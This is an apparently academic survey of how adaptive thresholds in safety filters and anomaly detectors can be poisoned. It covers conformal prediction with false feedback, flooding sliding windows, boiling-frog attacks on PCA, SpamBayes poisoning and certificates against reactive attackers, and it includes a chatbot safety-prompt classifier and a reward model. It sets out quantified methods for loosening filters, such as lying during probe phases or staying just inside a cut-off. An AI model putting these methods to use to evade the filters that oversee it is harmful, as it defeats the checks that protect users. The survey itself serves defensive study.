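| Method | Random flips with probability p | Blocks of Δ reports |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 2p | at least 100 percentage points |
| Ignoring impossible reports | p × share of items for which τ is in range | at least 50 percentage points |
| Probing | error from misestimating p, which shrinks only with more probes | f/Δ |

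The limits of 100 and 50 points arise because the formulas contain the larger of f and Δ − f, which is at least half of Δ. A limit of 100 points does not constrain a miss rate. With probing, blocks of 100 reports with at most five exceptions each leave a permanent allowance of 5 points, which shrinks only if longer blocks contain proportionally fewer exceptions.

For random flips, probing can remove the whole error in the long run only if the number of probes keeps growing. Wang and colleagues used 50 in one of their experiments. With p = 0.05 and τ always in range, their upper limit on the error is then about 27 percentage points at 95% confidence, even after unlimited ordinary reports. Lowering that limit to one point would take more than 33,000 probes. The limit is pessimistic, since an estimate of p from 50 probes is typically off by about 3 points, but even that shifts a 10% miss rate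 by 2.7 points, which is a lot for a safety filter.

Attacks are easier when attackers can predict the probes. In the block scheme, they can report truthfully on the first item and lie about the other 99, and the software will accept their reports. The assumption about f rules this out in theory, but an operator cannot enforce it.

With random flips, the 50 probes come first, so an attacker can raise the miss rate by lying only during that phase. Suppose an attacker falsifies nine of the 50 reports and none afterwards. The software estimates p at about 19% and keeps correcting for errors that no longer occur. With α = 0.1, the true miss rate settles at α(1−2p) + p for that mistaken p, which is 25%, and it remains 15 points too high for as long as the estimate stays in use. Wang and colleagues cap the estimate, but a cap below 19% would also prevent the method from correcting heavier random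 noise.

### Tests on photographs

Wang and colleagues tested both repairs on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. For each picture, the software produced a set of classes that should contain the right one 90% of the time. The test used 10,000 pictures and flipped each report independently with a fixed probability. The results are averages over 10,000 runs. Without a repair, the sets nearly always contained the right class, but only because they grew to include almost all 100 classes. The equivalent in a filter is blocking nearly everything. Ignoring impossible reports helped substantially but left the sets too large. Probing produced much smaller sets that contained the right class close to 90% of the time, and did almost as well as a version that knew p in advance.

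The other test used AVA, a collection of photographs rated for beauty, and the software had to give a range for each picture's average rating. True and false reports came in alternating stretches that lasted 200 reports on average in the main setting, and half of all reports were false in the long run. Frequent probes kept the hit rate near its target, but it drifted upward as probes became rarer. The ranges were widest when probes were either very frequent or very rare. Frequent probes increase the average width because most of them produce the widest possible range, while rare probes leave the software with an outdated estimate of whether the reports are true.

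Neither test involved a safety filter or an attacker. The false reports came from random processes that treated hits and misses alike, which pushes thresholds towards caution. The experiments therefore don't show how well the repairs work against someone who hides misses.

### Can a safety filter afford probes?

A probe at τ = 1 lets a harmful item through regardless of its content. With α = 0.1, five of the 50 probes let a harmful item through. A forum could probably tolerate five extra insults, but a filter that guards against instructions for biological weapons shouldn't deliberately let any through.

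With a target of 1%, the rounding in the method makes all 50 probes block everything. The probes therefore measure how often people report catches as misses, but not how often they hide misses. This is enough if both kinds of report are equally unreliable, but an attacker has no reason to make them so.

Blocking probes also cause harm, because the software cannot predict which comment will be toxic. On the forum, it would have to block every comment until a toxic one arrives. If one comment in ten is toxic, each probe blocks nine harmless comments on average. If only one input in 10,000 were harmful, each probe would block an average of 9,999 harmless ones.

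Fraud detection offers a precedent for letting some suspicious items through. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat described letting through a small random share of the payments that the model would have blocked, because otherwise nobody finds out whether they were fraudulent. In the simplest version the share is 5%. In a better one it falls as the fraud score rises, to perhaps one payment in 1,000 or 10,000 at the top score. Manapat imagines a risk team budgeting $10,000 a month for the resulting fraud. A safety filter could copy the falling curve and so rarely release its most suspicious items. But few safety filters can put a price on a mistake, as Stripe can, or learn the outcome, as Stripe does when a cardholder disputes the charge.

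Many operators wouldn't need the extreme thresholds, because their own logs show whether the filter blocked a comment. An attacker can't convince them that a blocked comment appeared on the site. The attacker has to lie about whether the comment was harmful instead, and no setting of τ exposes that lie. The model of flipped reports suits a system in which the software that updates τ receives only verdicts, for example from phones that filter messages locally.

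### False labels

A user can report a harmless comment as a toxic one that got through. This invented miss adds an item that shouldn't be in the count, and in the equation it weighs 1−α times as much as a false miss. An invented catch, a blocked harmless comment that somebody confirms as toxic, weighs only α times as much as a false catch. With a target of 5%, an attacker needs twenty invented catches to loosen the filter as much as one false catch does.

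Innocent mistakes about harmless items can do more damage than the formula for flipped reports suggests, because harmless items are so numerous. Suppose moderators check all 1,000 comments on the forum each day. They recognize all 100 toxic ones but mislabel 1% of the 900 harmless ones as toxic. The software then counts 109 toxic comments, and its 5% target allows the filter to miss 5.45 of them. Even if the filter catches every comment that really is toxic, it has to block 3.55 of the nine mislabeled ones. If the classifier scores these nine like other harmless comments, the filter can only do that by blocking about 39% of harmless comments.

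Einbinder, Bates and colleagues were more optimistic about mislabeled data in an earlier paper, *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022). They argued that prediction sets built from noisy labels usually still contain the true label often enough, unless someone designs the noise to prevent it. This is reassuring about a filter's misses, but not about the harmless comments it removes. The exception also applies to attackers, since they can design the noise.

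*Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (Xi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how wrong labels affect the rule of Gibbs and Candès. In its model, a random class replaces the correct label with probability ε, and the software itself then checks whether its prediction set contained that class. A wrong label therefore cannot produce an impossible report, such as a miss by a set that contains every class, and the cut-off never moves more than one step outside the score range. If the verdicts themselves were flipped, the cut-off could drift without limit. An operator who takes only the label from a reporter and everything else from the logs gets the same protection.

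The miss rate can still be wrong. Once random fluctuations have died out, Xi and colleagues find that it falls short of α by

ε/(1−ε) × (1 − α − average share of all classes in the prediction set).

With ε = 0.05, α = 0.1 and small sets, this comes to almost 4.7 percentage points. In their experiments on CIFAR-100 with a fixed step, the gap averaged 3.9 points across four scoring methods. At ε = 0.15 it was 8.0 points, and the sets contained an average of 37 of the 100 classes.

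Their correction subtracts the contribution expected from random labels, much as Wang and colleagues' reweighting does for random flips. At ε = 0.15, it cut the gap to 0.5 points and the sets to 9.4 classes. The method requires a value for ε, but a rough estimate may be enough. On an easier dataset with ten classes, an estimate of 26% when the true rate was 30% left a gap of 2.3 points, compared with 9.0 without correction.

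The bigger restriction is that every wrong class has to be equally likely. People who hide misses relabel harmful items as harmless and never the reverse. A correction for random noise loosens the filter, because random noise would have made it too strict, and this helps the attacker. For example, suppose α = 0.1, an attacker hides half of the misses, and the software corrects for random flips with p = 0.05. The true miss rate rises to 28%, compared with 20% without the correction.

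### Asking a trusted reviewer instead

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use reports on past decisions. For a small random share of inputs, the software makes no decision and asks for the correct label. It uses each label to work out how every candidate threshold would have done on that input, and it favors the thresholds with the best record. False reports from ordinary users therefore don't affect the threshold. A filter could hold the selected inputs for a trusted reviewer, so it wouldn't have to release anything harmful in order to adjust its threshold.

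The guarantee improves slowly with more inputs. Over 10,000 inputs with 32 candidate thresholds, the software asks about 4.6% of the time, and the expected hit rate can be up to 22 percentage points below the level the operator chose. Over a million inputs, it asks 1% of the time, and the expected hit rate can be up to 4.7 points below that level.

Unlike the tests on photographs, the experiments of Skalse and colleagues included safety prompts. A small language model sorted requests to a chatbot into one safe category and 13 categories of risk. Its accuracy was 79% on plain requests and 59% on requests disguised to evade a safeguard. With a chosen level of 75% and 64 candidate thresholds, the software's answers on the disguised requests contained the right category 72% of the time and listed three of the 14 categories on average. The software asked for a label about one time in twenty, and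 each of these cases was counted as a failure in calculating the 72%. The rule of Gibbs and Candès, which received the correct label after every input, gave somewhat shorter lists at the same hit rate.

This experiment assumed correct labels, and the proof requires all inputs to be fixed in advance, so an attacker may know the classifier and the algorithm but cannot react to what the filter does. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) allows an adversary who chooses each input in response to earlier decisions. There, the software receives the correct label only when its prediction set contained that label, and the feedback on its past predictions must be true.

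## Proofs for thresholds computed from recent traffic

A filter that computes τ from the scores of recent inputs doesn't need error reports, so false ones can't mislead it. But every input it stores affects its estimate of normal traffic, including inputs from an attacker. How far an attacker can move τ depends mainly on the hostile share ν and on whether the software stores the inputs it blocks.

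### Flooding a fixed share

Suppose a filter blocks the top share q of recent inputs, and an attacker supplies a share ν of them, all scoring 1. The flood uses up ν of the quota. The remaining q − ν falls on ordinary traffic, meaning everything the attacker didn't send, which makes up 1 − ν of the total. The filter therefore blocks

(q − ν)/(1 − ν)

of ordinary traffic, and none of it once ν reaches q.

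If the forum blocked the top 10% of its comments, it would normally block 100 of 1,000 a day. If an attacker added 50 blatant comments, the forum would block only 55 comments from other users, and if the attacker added 112, it would block none of theirs.

If a flood scoring 0 makes up a share ν of all traffic, the whole quota q falls on ordinary traffic, and the blocked share of ordinary traffic rises from q to q/(1 − ν). The flood must be half of all traffic to double that share, whatever the quota. A smaller quota raises fewer false alarms, but it also lets an attacker switch the filter off with a smaller share of traffic.

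This rule doesn't work if the window excludes blocked inputs, because τ would keep falling even without an attacker. The filter would compute its top 1% only from inputs that had passed, so τ would fall. Inputs that passed the new threshold would have lower scores, so τ would fall again.

### Flooding an average

Now suppose τ is the average score plus three standard deviations. Ordinary scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives τ = 0.25. An attacker supplies 5% of the traffic, all of it scoring 1, and the software stores all traffic, including what it blocks.

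The average rises to 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145. The variance is now 0.95 × 0.05² from the spread of ordinary scores plus 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.9² from the gap between the two groups. This comes to 0.041, so the standard deviation is 0.202 and

τ = 0.145 + 3 × 0.202 ≈ 0.75.

Most of the change in τ comes from the standard deviation, which has quadrupled. A flood of only 1% raises τ to 0.42. At 10%, τ exceeds 1 and the filter blocks nothing.

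Tightening this filter is much harder, at least as measured by τ. An attacker who sends half of all traffic does best with inputs that score about 0.075, and these lower τ only from 0.25 to 0.20. The harm can still be considerable. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve, the filter goes from blocking 0.13% of ordinary inputs to blocking 2.3%.

### Breakdown points, medians and trimming

Statisticians describe this kind of weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can push a statistic arbitrarily far from its proper value. For an average of unbounded numbers it is zero, because a single huge number can move the average anywhere. Scores between 0 and 1 limit how far the average can move, but adding three standard deviations can still push τ out of that range. The median has a breakdown point of 50%, because it stays among the ordinary scores until the attacker supplies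 half the data. An attacker needs to supply only a share q of the data to break the cut-off for the top share q upward, but 1 − q to break it downward, so the fixed-share filter is easy to loosen when q is small.

An operator could replace the average with the median, and the standard deviation with 1.48 times the median distance from the median. The factor of 1.48 makes this measure of spread match the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. In the example, a 5% flood then raises τ only from 0.25 to 0.26. A 20% flood raises it to 0.32, and a 40% flood raises it to 0.58.

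Trimming means discarding, say, the highest and lowest 10% of stored scores before averaging. It removes a 5% flood at score 1, but the attacker can respond with inputs that score just below the trimming line, each of which still has a small effect. The breakdown point is the share trimmed from each end, here 10%. Trimming also discards the extremes of honest traffic, so the remaining scores vary less and the operator has to correct the standard deviation upward.

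Neither method can reliably find the top 1% of ordinary traffic when an attacker supplies 1% or more. If 1% of stored inputs score 1, the scores look the same whether an attacker sent them or the forum had an unusually bad week. The median-based rule avoids this problem by estimating the tail from the middle of the distribution, but its accuracy depends on the shape it assumes. If it assumes a bell curve and ordinary scores have a longer tail, it may block far more inputs than the operator intended, even without an attack.

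### Staying just inside the cut-off

If a detector stores only the inputs it accepts, an attacker has to move its cut-off gradually. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces this problem to the design of virus and intrusion detectors. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) credits Nelson and Joseph (2006) with solving it for a detector that keeps all its data, and extends the analysis to detectors that discard old data.

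Kloft and Laskov's detector represents each input as a point whose coordinates are many measurements of that input. It stores the average of the accepted points, called the center, and flags any input farther than a fixed radius from it. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular input that lies outside this radius. The attacker knows the algorithm and the stored data, and can add inputs but cannot change or delete any. Kloft and Laskov consider this knowledge realistic because someone who can observe the protected service's traffic has roughly the same data as the detector.

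The same analysis applies to a single score. In the example above, the center is 0.10, the radius is 0.15 and τ is their sum. If the center rises by one radius, τ rises from 0.25 to 0.40.

The most effective hostile input lies on the line from the center to the target, exactly one radius out. If the detector started with n inputs and keeps everything, the first such input moves the center by 1/(n+1) radii, the next by 1/(n+2), and so on. After i hostile inputs, the displacement in radii is at most

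1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) inputs to move the center by D radii, a number that grows exponentially with D. Nelson and Joseph found that the growth stays exponential even if the detector retrains only a limited number of times.

With a window of fixed size n, every input moves the center by the same 1/n. The simplest version stores only the center and moves it a fraction 1/n of the way towards each accepted input. After i hostile inputs, the center has moved exactly i/n radii. If n = 10,000, moving the center by one radius takes 10,000 inputs, compared with about 17,200 for the detector that keeps every input. Three radii take 30,000 inputs instead of 191,000, and five take 50,000 instead of almost 1.5 million.

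Discarding old data makes the attack easier because that data would have slowed it. In a detector that keeps everything, the average always includes the honest inputs from before the attack and the attacker's early inputs, which soon lie behind the moving center and slow its movement. A detector with a fixed window gradually drops both sets of inputs.

Kloft and Laskov consider several rules for which input to drop. Dropping one at random gives the same average displacement, i/n. They treat dropping the oldest, which an ordinary sliding window does, as essentially equivalent, but it can be worse. The oldest inputs lie behind the center, so removing them also moves the center forward. If the attacker supplies all the traffic, the first n hostile inputs move the center by about e − 1, or 1.7, radii, and later ones move it by two radii per n inputs.

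Kloft and Laskov simulated a detector that drops the stored input most similar to the new one, a rule meant to slow the attack by keeping the window varied. They used a window of 100 points, 500 hostile inputs and between 2 and 100 measurements per input. The center still moved at a constant rate, which increased with the number of measurements. With few measurements, the attack progressed about as slowly as against the detector that keeps everything, but with many it was faster than against the simplest fixed window, because even the nearest stored point may then be far from the new one.

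Keeping every comment is impractical because the detector gradually stops adapting. After ten years, the forum would have stored 3.65 million comments, and a month of new slang would make up less than 1% of its baseline. Recovery from a successful attack would also be slow, since halving the displacement takes as many new honest comments as the forum has already stored.

### Why steady honest traffic restores a limit

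These bounds assume that the attacker supplies every input during the attack. Suppose instead that each input is hostile with probability ν and that honest inputs still average out at the original center. Hostile inputs lie one radius ahead of the current center and honest ones, on average, lie D radii behind it. The center stops moving when the two pulls balance:

ν × 1 = (1 − ν) × D, so D = ν/(1 − ν).

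The expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. The limit is 0.053 radii for an attacker with 5% of the traffic, 0.25 radii with 20%, one radius with 50%, and nine radii with 90%. In the simplest fixed window, when ν = 5%, the center covers about 61% of the distance to the limit during the first n inputs and 94% during the first 3n.

This result guarantees "bounded drift" in the sense of closeness, which the proofs for error reports did not. It also implies recovery, because once the attack stops, each honest input multiplies the displacement by 1 − 1/n, leaving about 5% of it after 3n honest inputs. A sliding window that drops its oldest inputs recovers completely after n.

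The limit applies to the center's average displacement, but the center fluctuates around that average. An attacker who needs to get only one input through can wait for a favorable fluctuation. For n = 1,000 and ν = 5%, the proof allows a long-run standard deviation of up to 0.024 radii, nearly half the limit. Longer windows reduce the fluctuations. In a simulation with n = 100,000, the center followed the predicted curve closely over 500,000 inputs.

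A long window also helps against attacks at quiet hours. A window of n = 10,000 comments covers ten days of forum traffic, and 500 hostile comments move the center by about 0.05 radii whether they arrive in one night or over the ten days. With n = 1,000, the same 500 comments move it by at least half a radius if they arrive in a night without honest traffic.

All of this depends on a fixed radius. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in the journal version of their paper, warn that updating the radius automatically would open it to poisoning as well. The example with three standard deviations shows how much this matters. Suppose the software leaves out blocked inputs but recomputes both the average and the standard deviation, while the attacker always aims just below τ. If ν is under 10%, τ settles at

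0.10 + 0.15/√(1 − 10ν),

which is 0.31 for ν = 5%. At 10% there is no balance, and τ keeps rising until the filter blocks nothing. A flood of blatant inputs needed almost the same share when the software stored everything, so leaving out blocked inputs slows the attack but barely changes the share that breaks the filter. For a cut-off of k standard deviations, the critical share is 1/(1 + k²). An operator who moves from three to four standard deviations to reduce false alarms therefore lowers it from 10% to 5.9%.

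The operator could also fix in advance which inputs may enter the baseline, for example by admitting only those that score below 0.25, even after τ has risen. Hostile inputs then can't move outward with the center. The balance becomes D = ν, so even an attacker who controls all traffic can move the center by at most one radius. However, the filter also can't follow honest traffic beyond that range.

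The table shows how high a patient attacker can push τ from its starting value of 0.25 in the example, if ordinary scores follow a bell curve.

| How the filter computes τ | ν = 5% | ν = 20% | ν = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average + 3 standard deviations, all inputs stored | 0.75 | above 1 | above 1 |
| Average + 3 standard deviations, blocked inputs left out | 0.31 | above 1 | above 1 |
| Median version, all inputs stored | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
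| Average + 0.15, all inputs stored | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Average + 0.15, blocked inputs left out | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Average + 0.15, only scores below 0.25 stored | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

### Stopping when false alarms rise

The limit of ν/(1 − ν) assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest inputs wherever the center goes. This assumption may fail in a space of many measurements. As the center moves towards the target, honest inputs on the far side fall outside the radius. The detector then flags them and stops learning from them, so they no longer pull the center back. An attacker who moves the center far enough could then move it faster and faster.

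Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the detector flags more than a share φ of honest inputs, it returns to its original center. Below that cap, the loss of honest inputs has two effects. The detector learns from only a share 1 − φ of honest inputs, which weakens their pull, and because the missing ones lie on the far side, the average of the rest shifts towards the target by up to φ radii. The new balance gives an expected displacement of at most

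(ν/(1 − ν) + φ)/(1 − φ).

For ν = 5%, a cap of 0.5% raises the limit only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii, while a cap of 5% raises it to 0.108. The proof also requires honest traffic to be symmetric along the direction of the attack, so that a reset doesn't itself help the attacker.

To enforce the cap, the operator has to know how many honest inputs the detector flags, but live traffic isn't labelled as honest or malicious. In their experiments, Kloft and Laskov measured this rate on 500 harmless requests they had set aside. For live use, they suggest holding back new data, perhaps for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate before the detector learns from it. The operator could instead measure the rate on a fixed collection of known harmless inputs, but the collection would become outdated as honest traffic changed.

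For a filter that blocks only high scores, this safeguard doesn't protect against loosening. As τ rises, the filter blocks fewer harmless inputs, so φ falls and never reaches the cap. However, loosening such a filter doesn't make it lose honest inputs, and the simpler limit of ν/(1 − ν) holds without the safeguard. The cap would help against tightening, which raises φ.

### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on requests to a web server at a Fraunhofer research institute. Over ten days they recorded 145,069 requests and drew a sample of 2,950 from them. For the attacks, they used Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security, to generate 69 examples of 20 exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

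An attacker has to turn the chosen point in space into a working web request, and finding the byte sequence that best matches a given point is computationally intractable in general. Kloft and Laskov built approximate matches by joining pieces of ordinary requests. An attacker could hide the result in a part of the request that the server ignores, though the unusual length might be noticed.

When the attacker supplied all new traffic, these approximations worked well enough. The detector started with 250 harmless requests, a radius that flagged 0.1% of them, and the rule that drops the most similar stored input. The center moved about half as fast as in the simplest fixed window. Even so, all 20 exploits got through, each after the attacker had sent fewer than 90 requests (2% to 35% of the number the window held).

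Kloft and Laskov next calculated what share of traffic an attacker would need when honest requests kept arriving. Rearranging the limit gives a critical share of D/(1 + D), where D is an exploit's distance outside the boundary, measured in radii. For the 20 exploits, D ranged from 0.058 to 0.179, so the critical share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. The paper's summary gives a range of 5% to 20%, which is wider than its figures support. Kloft and Laskov argue that such shares would be prohibitively expensive on a busy site.

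The low end of that range is not very reassuring for a small site, since 5.5% of the forum's traffic would be 58 comments a day. The upper end is also modest, because all these exploits looked quite similar to ordinary requests. An attacker would need half the traffic for an input one full radius outside the boundary.

Kloft and Laskov simulated attacks with two exploits to check the critical shares that the formula predicts. The most distant exploit targets a Microsoft web server through its WebDAV file-sharing feature. Its predicted share was 15.2% of traffic, and the attack failed at 5%, 10% and 14% and succeeded at 16%. The closest exploit targets the program ALT-N WebAdmin. Its predicted share was 5.5%, and the attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. Including a false-alarm cap of 0.5%, which Kloft and Laskov found practical in this setting, lowers the predictions slightly, to about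 14.8% and 5.0%, which still lie between the failures and the successes.

Security proofs and experiments rarely agree this closely. However, the simulations drew honest requests from a fixed collection, so they never changed as real traffic does. Other experiments have poisoned more complicated detectors, for which no comparable formula exists.

### Certificates against attackers who react

Most later work on provable limits to poisoning concerned data that an attacker corrupts once, before training. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated approximate upper limits on the damage to systems that remove outliers and then train on the rest. On one dataset, adding 3% poisoned data could raise the test error from 12% to 23%. When a filter keeps learning, an attacker has a further advantage because they can base each input on how the filter responded to the last.

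In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) developed a method for limiting how much damage an attacker can be shown to do to a learner that updates its settings after every input. Each input comes from the attacker with probability ν and otherwise from an unchanging honest source. The attacker has seen the whole history and may choose any input within a permitted range. The method calculates a certificate, which is an upper limit on the attacker's average damage in the long run.

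To compute a certificate, one chooses any function λ that assigns a number to each possible state of the learner. In the long run the learner's state settles into a steady statistical pattern, so the increases and decreases in λ cancel out. Adding the expected change in λ to the damage at each step therefore leaves the average damage unchanged. Since an average can't exceed the largest of its parts,

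average damage ≤ the largest possible value of (damage now + expected change in λ),

where the maximum runs over all states and all permitted hostile inputs. The proof of Gibbs and Candès rests on similar bookkeeping, with the movement of τ canceling out over time. Any λ gives a valid certificate, but a poor choice gives a uselessly high one. Bose and colleagues restrict λ to quadratic functions, which lets a computer search for a good one efficiently.

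A running average shows how this works. Let the center move 1/n of the way towards each input, let d be its distance from the honest average, and count d² as the damage. Honest scores have variance σ², and hostile inputs may lie up to R from the honest average. Choosing λ = nd² gives the certificate

(1 − 1/n)ν²R² + (νR² + (1 − ν)σ²)/n.

With R = 1, σ = 0.3, ν = 5% and n = 1,000, this is 0.0026, so the typical distance is at most 0.051. For large n, this bound on the distance approaches νR, the same limit as for the filter that accepts only a fixed range of scores into its baseline. The attacker gains nothing more by watching the learner, at least in terms of this average.

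The certificate holds without Kloft and Laskov's assumption that the attacker always makes the most effective short-term move, but it requires the permitted range to be fixed in advance. When the cut-off moves, the range available to an attacker who stays just inside it moves too, and the certificate would have to account for that.

In one set of experiments, Bose and colleagues estimated averages of 20 numbers at once and used random noise as a defense. They tuned the noise on ten randomly chosen sources of data and tested it on 50 others. Under attack, the learner with tuned noise had a much lower error than one without noise. This is puzzling, because noise shouldn't help here against the strongest attacker, who sees the whole history. That attacker can work out what noise the learner added and attack as if it weren't there, so the noise only increases the error. The benefit presumably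 depends on the particular attack tested.

The experiments with images are more convincing. A simple classifier had to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as handwritten 1s and 7s, while an attacker supplied between 1% and 5% of the training inputs. Bose and colleagues chose the learning rate and the strength of regularization by calculating certificates on other pairs of digits. Regularization is a penalty that pulls the classifier's settings towards zero and so keeps them within a known range. They then tried three attacks, two that adjusted the hostile inputs to the classifier's current settings and one that reversed labels. The damage always stayed below the certificate, as it should if the proof is right. Since stronger attacks may exist, the true worst case lies between the measured damage and the certificate.

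They also applied the method to a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a chatbot's answers and can be used to train the chatbot. The model learned from ratings of helpfulness and correctness in a public dataset. Badly chosen settings produced high certificates and were more vulnerable to the attacks in the test, so an operator could compare settings by their certificates before deployment.

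None of these learners adjusts a blocking threshold. The general inequality would apply to a learner that does, with damage defined as, for example, the miss rate at the current τ, but someone would still have to find a λ that gives a useful limit. Even then, the certificate would limit only the long-run average, as the guarantee of Gibbs and Candès does.

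## Controlled attacks on detectors that keep learning

Kloft and Laskov could calculate how much traffic an attacker needed because their detector stored little more than an average. Many other detectors learn a more complicated model of normal traffic, and researchers have run experiments to test how far an attacker can distort it.

### Boiling the frog

Some of the earliest experiments concerned internet backbones, where operators measure traffic volume on every link. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which these volumes usually vary together, such as a rise on most links each morning. A PCA detector subtracts variation along those directions and raises an alarm if the remainder exceeds a threshold.

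An attacker who plans to flood one route can prepare by sending bursts of junk traffic, or chaff, along it while the detector is learning. If the bursts are large enough, a PCA detector treats variation along that route as normal and later subtracts most of the flood as well. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) compared attackers who knew nothing about current traffic, who could see one link, and who could see the whole network. In its experiments, chaff that added only 10% to traffic volume raised the miss rate sevenfold, and keeping more principal components did not help.

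*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes a slower version, the "boiling frog" attack. The attacker starts with very little chaff and adds more after each retraining. Since each retraining makes the detector tolerate slightly more, the next increase doesn't stand out. These attacks needed much less chaff than the fast ones and took only moderately longer.

Both versions exploit PCA's use of the directions of greatest variance, because a few extreme values can dominate the variance. The ANTIDOTE defense instead uses the directions in which a median-based measure of spread is greatest. It also replaces the usual threshold formula, which assumes that the remainder follows a bell curve and relies on its variance, with one based on the median, the typical distance from the median, and a distribution with longer tails. Rubinstein and colleagues found that this detector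 did much better than the original under poisoning and about as well without it.

### When robust thresholds raise false alarms

Methods that discount extreme values also discount extreme values that are genuine. *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh, studies a detector of false meter readings, such as those from electricity theft, in a community of 200 houses. Each day the software divides the harmonic mean of the houses' consumption by the arithmetic mean. Low readings reduce the harmonic mean more than the arithmetic mean, so the ratio falls when some meters under-report. The software adds up the ratio's recent departures from its usual range and raises an alarm if the total crosses an upper or a lower threshold.

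The detector learns both thresholds from past totals. A loss function determines how strongly each total pulls on the threshold. With a squared loss, the pull grows with distance, so a few extreme values can move the threshold a long way. With an absolute loss, all values pull equally. The Huber loss behaves like the squared loss for values near the threshold and like the absolute loss for values farther away. With the Cauchy loss, distant values pull less and less. The Cauchy loss resisted poisoning best, both when the attacker altered the stored totals and when the attacker could only falsify readings from some of the meters.

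Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee, in *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection*, also measured false alarms when there was no attack. The detector raised one every 364 days with the squared or absolute loss, every 314 days with the Huber loss, and every 116 days with the Cauchy loss. A utility with 1,000 such communities would have to investigate about 3,200 false alarms a year with the Cauchy loss, compared with 1,000 with the squared or absolute loss. Households behave irregularly, so some of the extremes that the Cauchy loss discounts reflect real behavior.

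Their own method uses the Tukey biweight loss, under which values beyond a certain distance have no influence. It also weights totals above and below the threshold unequally and averages the losses differently. They report fewer false alarms than with the Cauchy loss and less undetected theft than with the others.

In Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee's example attack, 30% of the meters under-reported for one month. This lowered the lower threshold, as the attacker wanted, but also raised the upper one. They attribute this to the usual range, whose width depends on a standard deviation. One kind of false reading can therefore hide later fraud in both directions. Longer attacks did more damage regardless of the loss function. The software fits the lower threshold only to days with a negative total, so a poisoned month, which is 8% of a year, can make up a much larger share of the data used for that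 fit.

### Retuning the thresholds of a poisoned spam filter

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) uses a moving threshold to defend SpamBayes, an open-source email filter. SpamBayes scores each message from 0 to 1. By default, it classifies messages scoring up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam, and those in between as "unsure". The researchers sent it spam containing the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups. The filter correctly learned that these messages were spam, so it began to associate every word in them with spam. When the attack messages made up 1% of 10,000 training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

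The attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so Nelson and colleagues hoped that new thresholds could still separate the two. They trained the filter on half of the messages and used it to score the other half. At any threshold, some spam scores below it and some legitimate mail scores above it. They put the lower threshold where spam accounted for 5% of these errors and the upper one where it accounted for 95%.

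With these thresholds, the filter never classified legitimate mail as spam, even when attack messages made up 10% of the training set, and it marked only a moderate share of legitimate mail as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even with 1% attack messages. Some email programs put unsure messages in the inbox, so their users would see nearly all the spam. The attack had made the scores of spam and legitimate mail overlap, so no thresholds could separate them.

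A second defense removed the attack messages before training. For each new message, the software trained small filters with and without it and counted how many of 50 test messages each filter misclassified. Every attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off separated the two groups perfectly. The test was small, with 105 attack messages and 120 ordinary ones.

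The second defense failed when the attacker wanted to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to include. This has little effect on other mail, so testing each message against old mail can't reveal the damage to the bid, which hasn't arrived yet. With 300 such messages added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the classification of 12 out of 20 target emails.

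### One computer against shared thresholds

*How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020), a study by the security company F-Secure, examines thresholds that many customers share. It used records from 247 computers. Each computer counted which programs started which others over 24 hours, and a server added up the counts. The detector gives low scores to pairs of common programs that rarely occur together, such as Microsoft Word starting a command prompt. Thresholds at the lowest 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on of all recorded launches sort these pairs into categories of increasing suspicion.

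The attacker controls one computer, submits false counts once, and wants a suspicious pair to look normal after the next update. The direct way is to report many launches of that pair so that it no longer looks rare. The attacker can calculate how many launches to report from the previous day's data. Reporting that number worked about half the time, and reporting 20% more always worked.

The indirect way is to report launches of other pairs with even lower scores. These fill up the most suspicious categories, just as blatant comments use up the quota of a filter that blocks the top 1%. The attacker moved one pair from the lowest 0.001% of launches to between 0.01% and 0.1% by inventing 9,047 launches (0.04% of the total). Moving another pair from the lowest 0.01% to between 1% and 10% took 345,466 invented launches (1.5% of the total). Both results agree with the calculation for filters that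 block a fixed share of traffic.

The average computer reported 91,007 launches a day, so another 9,047 would hardly be noticeable, and the change in the thresholds looked like ordinary drift. Kirichenko and colleagues think an operator who monitored the thresholds during retraining would catch the larger attack.

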